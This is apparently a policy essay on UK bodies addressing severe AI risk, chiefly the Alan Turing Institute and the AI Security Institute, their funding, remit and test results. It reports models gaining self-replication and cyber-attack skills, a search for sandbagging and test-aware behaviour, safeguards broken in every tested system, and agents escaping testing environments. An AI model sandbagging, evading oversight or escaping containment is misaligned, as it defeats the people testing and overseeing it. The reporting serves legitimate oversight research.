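Soon afterwards, Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive since July 2023, resigned, and Kyle, the minister, left the department in the September reshuffle. Some employees wanted a complete change of leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

The next review came in 2026 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which a body needs to advise ministers on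 uncertain dangers. UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to develop a plan, which outsiders would assess.

Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (30 November 2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money after a "torrid period". That is good news for the institute's survival, but value for money depends on what the government wants to buy, and the government has not so far asked the Turing for much research on severe AI risk.

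### How much of its work concerned severe risk

The best evidence comes from the EPSRC review. The institute gave the panel a list of its five most significant activities, and the panel picked out five more. None of the ten is about AGI or loss of control. They include jet engine design, ethics guidance, work with the security services, student research events and a national AI conference.

The institute had worked on several hundred projects in five years, so a list of ten does not prove that nobody there studied severe risks. Some of its work was also relevant to such risks. Research on explaining AI decisions overlaps with interpretability, and standards could eventually help inspectors verify developers' claims. But if the Turing had a substantial programme on severe long-term risk, neither its managers nor the panel considered it important enough to list. By the time the panel reported,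 ministers had given that subject to a new body, the AI Safety Institute, and the panel found no agreed account of how the two should relate.

The turn to defence does not appear to have changed this much. Research on spotting enemy disinformation, for instance, is security work, but it would not help anyone stop an AI system that had escaped its developer. In October 2026 the institute's new head, George Williamson, told The Guardian that its priority was national resilience, according to UA.News' summary of the interview, *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He did not want the UK to depend on foreign AI that it could not check or control and that others could switch off. His plans included smaller British models and work on weather forecasting, farming and disinformation. He was worried about losing access to AI, whereas the 2021 sentence on AGI was about losing control of it.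 The two concerns could overlap, because a hospital that has prepared for a foreign company to cut off its AI is also better prepared to shut that AI down itself.

### An institute, a government unit or grants

A government that wants more research on severe risk can pay an independent institute, set up a unit of its own, or fund universities through UKRI.

| | Independent institute | Unit inside government | Grants through UKRI |
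|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Can publish findings that ministers dislike, but needs their money | Ministers control it unless the law protects it | Expert reviewers choose the projects, though ministers influence the themes |
| Access to models and secrets | By agreement, case by case | Usually the best, but companies can refuse | Mostly open models and public information |
| Pay | Sets its own salaries within a tight budget | Civil service scales, unless ministers allow exceptions | University scales |
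| Continuity | Depends on the next funding review | A reorganisation can end it | Projects end after a few years, but the researchers often stay in the field |

The Turing's history shows how little independence a charity has when it relies on one funder. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty* reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute was independent, but he still told it what to work on, and it largely complied. A government is entitled to decide what it pays for, but this would become a problem if the institute found that ministers were badly prepared for an AI emergency, because those ministers would also decide its next grant.

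Private money brings different pressures. Meta, which develops AI models, gave $1m through the Turing for fellowships that place AI experts in public services. That is a small sum next to £100m, and it pays for practical work rather than safety tests. But if the institute were also inspecting Meta's models, it would be better off without the money.

The Turing's founders protected it poorly from outside pressure. Chalmers (2025) blames the politicians of 2010–15 for handing science policy to universities, research councils and other interested parties instead of building national capabilities. The EPSRC panel wanted a broader board on which nobody had a veto. Vetoes protect the members who hold them without making the institute independent.

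A unit inside government has the best chance of seeing classified material, and companies may trust it more with their unreleased models, though it can still struggle to get those models. UA.News reports that leading AI laboratories asked that the British government's testers not receive their models until the equivalent American body had checked them. If this delayed the hypothetical monitoring unit by three months, hospitals would lose a third of the time they needed to prepare. An institute or a university would probably have to wait even longer.

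Every public body has a problem with pay because AI companies can offer far more. Ministers can allow a government unit to pay above normal civil service rates, while an institute has more control over salaries but must find the money. Universities can let researchers choose their own questions, which attracts some people who could earn more elsewhere. But that freedom is less useful for work such as monitoring, which requires running the same tests every few months whether or not the results are interesting.

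None of the options guarantees continuity. Between July 2023 and October 2026, the Turing had three leaders, including an acting one. The Office for AI, a government unit, became part of a larger directorate less than three years after ministers put it in charge of assessing long-term risk. A grant-funded project usually has a fixed end date, but when the government funds 30 university teams, the research does not depend on a single director or minister. If a few teams fail or lose their leaders, the others can continue.

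Grants also draw on much more money. UKRI's five-year strategy includes more than £1.6bn for AI, according to *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*, a summary by the trade body techUK. "Responsible AI" is one of six priority areas, and UKRI wants to fund systems that people can understand and oversee. The summary gives no separate figure for severe risks. One per cent of the total would be £16m, slightly more than the panel's minimum for a year of the Turing's core funding. So far, UKRI has often favoured useful applications. In October 2026 UKRI (2026) announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety.

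UKRI can be slow, especially when researchers need expensive equipment. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* describes a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. The auditors expected the UK's national supercomputer, Archer2, to close 13 months before its replacement was ready. In the invented monitoring example, that gap is long enough for the score to double twice. The auditors also found that for almost two years UKRI's infrastructure projects could not bring spending forward, even when others ran late, which left £18m unspent.

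The eight kinds of research therefore belong in different places. Alignment theory and interpretability suit grants, because nobody knows which approach will work and grants let several teams try different ones. UKRI would need to set money aside for them, or they would compete with medicine and clean energy for funds. Dangerous-capability tests, inspections of developers and incident investigations belong in government, which can handle secrets and could acquire legal powers. Officials have to run the scenario exercises because they need the practice.

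Resilience research is the best fit for the Turing. It already works with the security services, the health service and industry, and UKRI's reviewers have asked for a mission centred on resilience. The institute could find out which essential services depend on the same few AI models and test how well those services run without them. For this work it would need less access to unreleased models than a testing body does, and the findings would be useful even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system.

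The monitoring unit is the hardest to place, because it needs inside access and the freedom to report bad news. The Office for Budget Responsibility, a public body, offers a partial solution. It relies on government data, but Parliament gave it a legal duty to publish its own economic forecasts, whether or not they suit the Chancellor. An AI monitoring unit with a similar duty could keep its test tasks secret while publishing the scores, the margins of error and the date of each warning. Ministers could still ignore a warning, but MPs would know that ministers had received it.

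## The AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the government began building a body similar to the monitoring unit described above. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened that November as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and tracks how fast they are improving. Unlike the Office for Budget Responsibility, it has no legal duty to publish what it finds, and companies do not have to show it their models.

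### Why policy changed in 2023

In the March 2023 White Paper, ministers left AI to existing regulators. By November they had set up a research body whose subjects included loss of control over AI. Several well-known events happened in between, but the dates rule out some obvious explanations for this change.

The release of ChatGPT is the best-documented cause of the institute's creation. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. She wrote that rapid progress in AI had taken people by surprise, and the UK government gave the institute the mission of minimising such surprises.

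In April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and Donelan announced a taskforce with £100m to spend. Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* gives its first name as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many uses.) Besides working on safety, it had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. When ministers turned it into the institute, they left the other two tasks with the department. They described the £100m as a record investment in AI safety, although it was originally for all three purposes.

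On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The government had already announced the taskforce by then, but the statement may have influenced what followed. About a week later Sunak announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety, and on 26 October he quoted the statement in the speech announcing the institute. The quotation shows that he found the statement useful for explaining his decision, but he might have decided the same without it.

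The Government Office for Science published its paper on the future risks of frontier AI the same week as that speech. Its officials set out five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. They wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that people failed to control, but that many experts thought it very unlikely. This was more careful than the 2021 strategy because it separated what officials could not rule out from what they expected. Ministers may have seen drafts, but no public document shows that the paper led to the institute's creation.

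The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not oblige any of them to act. Sunak had announced the institute a week before the summit, as Donelan (2023) told a Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

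The summit helped settle how the institute would get access to models. Leading companies had already promised the taskforce priority access. Landi (2023) reports in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* that, as the summit closed, Sunak confirmed a deal for the institute to test models before release.

The *International AI Safety Report* also began at Bletchley, where the countries attending agreed to commission a review of the science. The UK government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the institute provided the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to support the same account of the evidence. An early version came out in May 2024, just before a second summit in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's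 *Fourth progress report*.

### Status and remit

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal existence of its own. Ministers could merge it into something else, as they did with the Office for AI. It is not a regulator. The founding paper gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and sharing information between companies, governments and the public.

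The UK government listed four subjects for the first tests:

- abilities that could help people do harm, such as making weapons or hacking
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards that developers put on their models
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

The government said that the institute would never declare a system "safe" and would not be responsible for any decision to release one. The government also admitted that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model could do.

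The review of the Alan Turing Institute had found no agreed account of how it and AISI should relate. The minister's answer to Parliament in July 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), described AISI's role as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the Turing as the national institute for its whole field. This distinguishes their purposes but leaves the institutes free to overlap on subjects such as cyber-security.

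### Staff, budget and grants

AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By September 2026 it had more than 100, many of whom had taken a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government's worry that it could never compete with AI companies for staff has so far proved exaggerated, at least for a body of this size.

AISI's annual budget is about £66m, according to the same article, an opinion column. No official document cited here confirms the figure, but it fits the other numbers. The column also reports that AISI received £240m in 2025, which would last about three and a half years at that rate. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, puts the institute's total government backing at £360m. In 2023 ministers promised to continue the taskforce's yearly funding until the end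 of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The October 2026 Budget added another £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's budget will rise to about £106m a year if it spends this over three years, or about £90m a year if it spends it over five.

The institute spends £66m, or roughly £660,000 for each member of its technical staff. Salaries can account for only part of this. Testing takes a lot of computing power, and AISI also pays for research elsewhere.

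In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a £5m Challenge Fund for small grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Its larger Alignment Project directly addresses the worry in the 2021 strategy by paying outside researchers to work on alignment. When the project started in 2025, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said in a statement quoted by Greenberg, a technology journalist, that highly capable misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". In February 2026 AISI named the first grant recipients and said that new partners had brought the total to £27m.

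That is nine times the £3m that the 2019 notes on AI policy suggested spending to match the whole world's technical safety work. It is less than 2% of what UKRI plans to spend on AI over five years.

### What the tests found about loss of control

The AI Security Institute at first shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. It published its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. Testers usually gave each model each task ten times. They used written questions, simulated computer networks, attempts by experts to break safeguards, and trials comparing people who had AI help with people who did not.

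Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control: capabilities, a harmful tendency and opportunity. These conditions are useful for interpreting the results.

The most striking finding on capabilities is that models have become much better at the skills they would need to self-replicate, or make working copies of themselves on other computers. AISI wrote 20 tests of these skills and tracked 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

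Despite the 60% result, AISI concluded that those models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves across the internet in real-world conditions. The tests were simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. AISI also found that models were better at the early steps than the later ones, and a low chance of success at any step reduces the chance of completing them all.

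That reassurance depends on how many attempts a model gets. With five independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. A failed attempt might alert somebody, though, so governments have good reason to find out whether cloud companies would notice one.

AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no model that wrote that it intended to underperform, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. If the tests were independent, finding no cases in 2,700 would suggest a true rate below about 0.1%. But this estimate covers only sandbagging that models revealed in text the monitor could read. Researchers have shown that models can underperform subtly when asked to, and AISI's detection methods became less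 accurate as tasks became harder. The result is reassuring about the models of 2025 but is weak evidence about more capable ones.

AISI's evidence on opportunity comes from ordinary business use. It studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI agents and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents carry out transactions as well as read information. The survey could not show how many people used these tools or whether they worked as advertised. Still, if companies are giving agents more control over money for commercial reasons, the third condition may be met without any model escaping.

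This evidence shows that one condition was changing quickly and another was starting to change, which is more than ministers knew when they promised to monitor AI in 2021. It does not show how likely people are to lose control.

### How quickly cyber abilities are growing

AISI's most useful forecast is about hacking. It uses the invented monitoring unit's method, but is based on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

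In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. At the newer rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times.

This makes a large difference to planners. Starting from 16 minutes, models would take about 39 months to reach an eight-hour task at the slower rate, and about 23 months at the faster one. Actual progress was faster than both. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. It completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI said it could not yet tell whether these two models were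 exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The set had only six long tasks, too few to measure the best models precisely. To compare new models with old ones, AISI also limited how much text each model could process, which made all of them look weaker. But the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Data from METR, an American non-profit that tests models on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

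AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to link many steps together. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

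These networks were small, and nobody was defending them. The testers had also given the models a way in. AISI is now adding active defences, which should make its results more relevant to hospitals and banks. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into at least some real systems, though one incident does not show how often they would succeed.

The cyber results matter for severe risk because they suggest that attackers who get hold of the best models will soon need much less skill, and because an uncontrolled system might also use hacking. They provide no evidence that a model would attack anyone without instructions.

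Keeping the best models away from criminals gives defenders some time, but less than before. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most open models released in 2025. With the 4.7-month doubling time, the current gap equals about one to one and a half doublings.

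AISI has since warned that even its methods may use too little computing power. A model often does better when testers let it use more, so a test that limits computing power can make it look harmless, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The need for larger tests is a good argument for at least part of the institute's extra £120m.

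### Biological risks and safeguards

AISI compared models with people who had biology PhDs on a set of difficult written questions in the field. The experts averaged 38%, and by 2025 the best model was scoring around 61%.

A trial with non-experts is more informative about misuse, because what matters to a terrorist group is what its members could do with a model's help. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) of those who used only the internet.

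Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply that about 54% of the AI group did. If 2% had succeeded, it would imply about 9%. The participants wrote instructions, and following them in a laboratory is a separate skill. The trial supports treating AI-assisted biological attacks as a serious possibility, but it does not show that a novice could carry one out.

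Safeguards have improved, though unevenly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards. But its testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have examined, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to break. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend on how much money and effort the developer had put in. This strengthens the case for outside testing, since a careless company could sell a very capable model with weak safeguards and its customers might never know.

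### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The 2023 test programme had included bias and discrimination, which the change removed. Other research on social effects continued. The December 2025 report includes experiments on political persuasion and a survey in which 33% of 2,028 people in the UK said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. AISI says it studies social effects closely linked to what models can do and leaves broader economic and environmental effects to others.

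Loss of control stayed in AISI's remit after the name change. When Hogarth announced the first grants under the new name, he listed human oversight of autonomous systems among their subjects. The Alignment Project started after the change, and the December report calls it a research priority to track abilities that could help AI evade control. AISI's directors also wrote about loss of control in their November 2026 letter to Burnham.

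The new name is still confusing. In 2023 the government defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack and "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI in general, so a model that acted against its developer's wishes would be a safety problem. The institute now uses "security" to mean something closer to national security. A reader who knew only the name could easily think the institute had stopped working on models that act against their developers' wishes, though much of its alignment funding goes to that problem.

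The government had published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* a month before the change. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote its 50 recommendations, most of which concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. He also recommended that the government keep supporting the institute and expand it. Like the 2021 strategy, the plan combined a large programme for growth with a small part on severe risks, but by 2025 the work on those risks had an organisation, a budget and staff.

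Ministers had linked safety with growth from the start, though some people saw the plan and the new name as a retreat from safety. The founding paper said that more people would adopt a safer technology. HM Treasury made the same argument in October 2026, saying that the economic benefits of AI depended on infrastructure and businesses that could withstand the risks. This argument is convincing for dangers that worry customers, such as hacking, but it is less helpful when safety and growth conflict, for example if a test result suggests that a company should delay a profitable model. Neither the plan nor the founding paper explains which aim would then come first.

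### Distant catastrophe and present harms

The most prominent criticism of the 2023 turn came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called the government's view of AI safety too narrow. The committee compared its expectations for the next three years with the government's White Paper (Antoniou, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, 2024). It also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024).

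The committee did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. When the Lords debated its report that November, one peer said it had identified risks "from minor through to catastrophic". The peer was also deeply worried about the "breakneck pace" of development without regulation (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). People could therefore accept the committee's evidence and still disagree about whether the government was worrying too much or too little.

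The committee's three years are nearly over, and events have supported some of its advice. The cyber-attacks of 2026 were the kind of near-term threat it wanted ministers to take seriously, and AISI discovered that September that the committee was also right about dependence on foreign technology. But the work the committee thought too narrow has also helped with near-term threats. AISI began measuring how well models could act alone partly out of concern about loss of control, and the same measurements now help the government warn businesses about hackers.

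Other critics were more concerned about fairness than growth. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They said it concentrated on speculative dangers and left out the people already affected by AI, such as workers hired or dismissed by algorithm.

Supporters of the institute can reply that other public bodies already deal with these harms. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, enforces data protection law and has said that it regularly supervises AI developers. A government does not have to study every harm in the same institute, and a body with about 100 technical staff would do its work badly if it tried to study them all.

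That answer is only partly satisfactory, because the other bodies would also need technical staff and access to models. The October 2026 package included £10m a year to study how AI will change jobs, less than a sixth of AISI's budget. Job losses are already a concern for many people, while loss of control may never happen. A larger budget for AISI can still be reasonable, since testing models is expensive and the possible harm is greater, but ministers have not published a comparison to justify this split. The critics' best argument is that the government chose a specialist body for one group of risks and has never explained why the others don't need one.

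### Dependence on companies and on Washington

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take a new law.

For almost three years the arrangement worked well. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies had reasons to cooperate, since the testing was free and let them fix flaws before criminals found them.

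In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. (Most accounts, including Cavanaugh and Camilleri's, attribute the request to the White House, but UA.News attributes it to the laboratories.) In a letter published that month, AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had also lost access to other models.

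Access returned after 17 days, and by October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a 17-day delay is only about an eighth of a doubling, so it probably did little harm to the institute's forecasts. The delay would matter much more if a company released a dangerous model during it. The episode also showed that the companies' goodwill was not enough, because another government could override it. A British law requiring companies to share models would have the same problem, since American firms would have to obey Washington first.

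Relying on goodwill may also make a tester less frank. AISI said in its December 2025 report that it did not mean to compare particular models or developers, and its testers asked The New York Times, which had watched them at work, not to name one system. Security is a good reason to withhold names, since naming a weak model would tell criminals which one to use. But the public can't tell whether AISI withholds a name for security or to keep a company friendly. AISI did name the models in its May 2026 cyber results, which suggests that it can publish awkward findings about its partners.

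Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI prepare for a time when it has access to fewer unreleased models. It could help set standards for private testing firms, many of which already use Inspect, its free testing software. It could also develop ways to verify what companies and AI agents have done, and Britain might be more trusted to do this because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly and would rather it did not become a research funder. The Alignment Project looks like a reasonable exception, because grants for theory do not depend on access to unreleased models and would stay useful if Washington cut off that access again.

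### No power to stop a release

AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company can release it anyway. In August 2026 Narayan said that ministers would consider making tests before deployment compulsory if public safety required it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Compulsory testing alone would still not let the government block a model, because a company could fail the test and release the model anyway.

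There is a case for keeping AISI as it is. Companies may show more to a researcher than to an inspector who can block their product. The tests are also not yet good enough to support many bans. AISI has said that it probably underestimates what models can do, and its self-replication results do not show whether a model would succeed outside a laboratory. A regulator that relied on these tests alone would sometimes approve dangerous models and block harmless ones.

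These are reasons for caution about how a power would work, and for giving it to a separate regulator. Air accident investigators, for example, cannot ground an airline, but the aviation regulator can, and it can use their findings. For AI, the UK has set up the equivalent of the investigators but not of the regulator. If AISI found an alarming result tomorrow, ministers could call the company, warn the public and perhaps use laws written for other purposes.

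A power over releases would also not cover some of the dangers. In the incidents that prompted Narayan's comments, agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing environments and reached other organisations' systems, which did not require anyone to release a model. A law to prevent this would have to cover companies' internal use of models, which mostly happens in the United States, where British inspectors have no authority.

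## How much public money the risk justifies

Ministers have never published a calculation justifying the size of AISI's budget, which is about £66m a year. The Treasury has standard rules for deciding how much to spend on saving lives, and these give a starting point even for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The basic sum

A safety measure is worth its cost if:

fall in probability × people at risk × value of a prevented fatality > cost

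The value of a prevented fatality is the benefit, in money, that a government assigns to preventing one statistical death when it appraises a policy. Suppose a crash barrier lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers. On average it will prevent one death, though nobody will know whose. If each driver would pay £20 for the extra safety, preventing that death is worth £2m to them as a group.

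The UK has about 69 million people. If an AI catastrophe killed all of them, and each death were valued at £2m, the loss would be £138 trillion. A programme that lowered the chance of this by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about £1.4bn.

The same calculation can start from the cost. At £2m per death prevented, AISI's £66m has to prevent an average of 33 deaths a year to be justified. Each year's work would do that if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 2.1 million. If the budget rises to £106m a year, the reduction would have to be 1 in 1.3 million. The reduction also has to be larger for smaller disasters. For one that killed 69,000 people, £66m of work would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 2,100.

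*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, calls such a threshold a "switching value" and tells officials to calculate one for their preferred option. A switching value of 1 in 2.1 million means that AISI has to achieve very little to be worth its budget, but it is not evidence that AISI achieves that much.

### The official value of a death

The round figure of £2m is close to the official ones. The Green Book refers to a data book maintained by the Department for Transport for the exact number. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2.264m in 2025 prices in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. Of that, £1.694m is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. Using the £2.264m figure, a fall in risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth about £1.6bn to the UK.

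Some academics think the official value of preventing a death is far too low. In a study reported by The London Economic, they called the existing method invalid and proposed £8.59m, which would raise the £1.4bn to £5.9bn. The Department for Transport has said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that a cross-government group is keeping the value under review. The choice of value matters a great deal for road schemes, where costs and benefits are often close, but less for AI, where the uncertainty about probabilities is much larger than a fourfold change in the value.

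A more basic difficulty is that the official value applies to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death could not pay £2m to avoid certain death, and the whole country could not pay £138 trillion, which is more than 40 times its annual output. The formula is reasonable for a programme that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, but would not be for one that claimed to prevent certain extinction.

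Officials normally discount future benefits by 3.5% a year, but the Green Book sets a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health, so a death prevented in ten years' time counts for about 86% of one prevented today. The Green Book also tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of people proposing a project to underestimate its costs and exaggerate its benefits. They are supposed to base the correction on how wrong similar forecasts were in the past, but no such record exists for preventing an AI catastrophe.

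### A case that counts only people now alive

Many people who worry about extinction argue that if humanity survives, trillions of future people might live good lives, so even a tiny increase in the chance of survival could outweigh anything that happens this century. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reject this argument as a basis for government policy, because a government that followed it consistently would cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be right to do so.

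They argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, using the United States as their example. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities mainly from Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who co-wrote *Future Proof*. For the next hundred years, he estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% a decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

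Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400bn over the decade. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7m, the bottom of the US transport department's range, and discount by 7% a year as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade. The benefits are still worth $646bn. About 80% of that ($517bn) goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting future generations. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

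This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only an unusual moral philosophy can justify spending on extreme risks. It supports spending on AI less directly, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10bn of the package. Almost all the rest is for pandemics, including new vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for unfamiliar pathogens in waste water. On their most cautious assumptions, the $10bn for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

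The calculation is also less favourable for a smaller country. Cutting the risk of the same kind of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about £66bn to the UK, valuing each death prevented at £2m and using the Treasury's discount rate. The UK could not justify paying for the whole package, but it could justify paying a share. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that very expensive measures might be worth funding only if several countries split the bill.

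### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reached much larger figures, also without counting future generations. He began with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than that. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The two risks also differ in that people who stayed at home in 2020 knew that avoiding others would protect them, while no equally obvious precaution exists for AI.

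In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The best division satisfies:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum and assumes the risk is 1%. He values a life at 180 times a year's consumption, because US agencies value a life at about $10m and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%.

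In the baseline for his main results, Jones assumes that spending can never remove more than half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
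| A life is worth $5m | 8.3 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Spending falls to zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, this happens if the risk is 0.1%, if the share of the risk that can be removed is a fifth as large, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

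However, the supposedly best policy in the baseline result costs about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 for each American at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m a life. The error appears to come from mismatched units in the March 2025 draft, which counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

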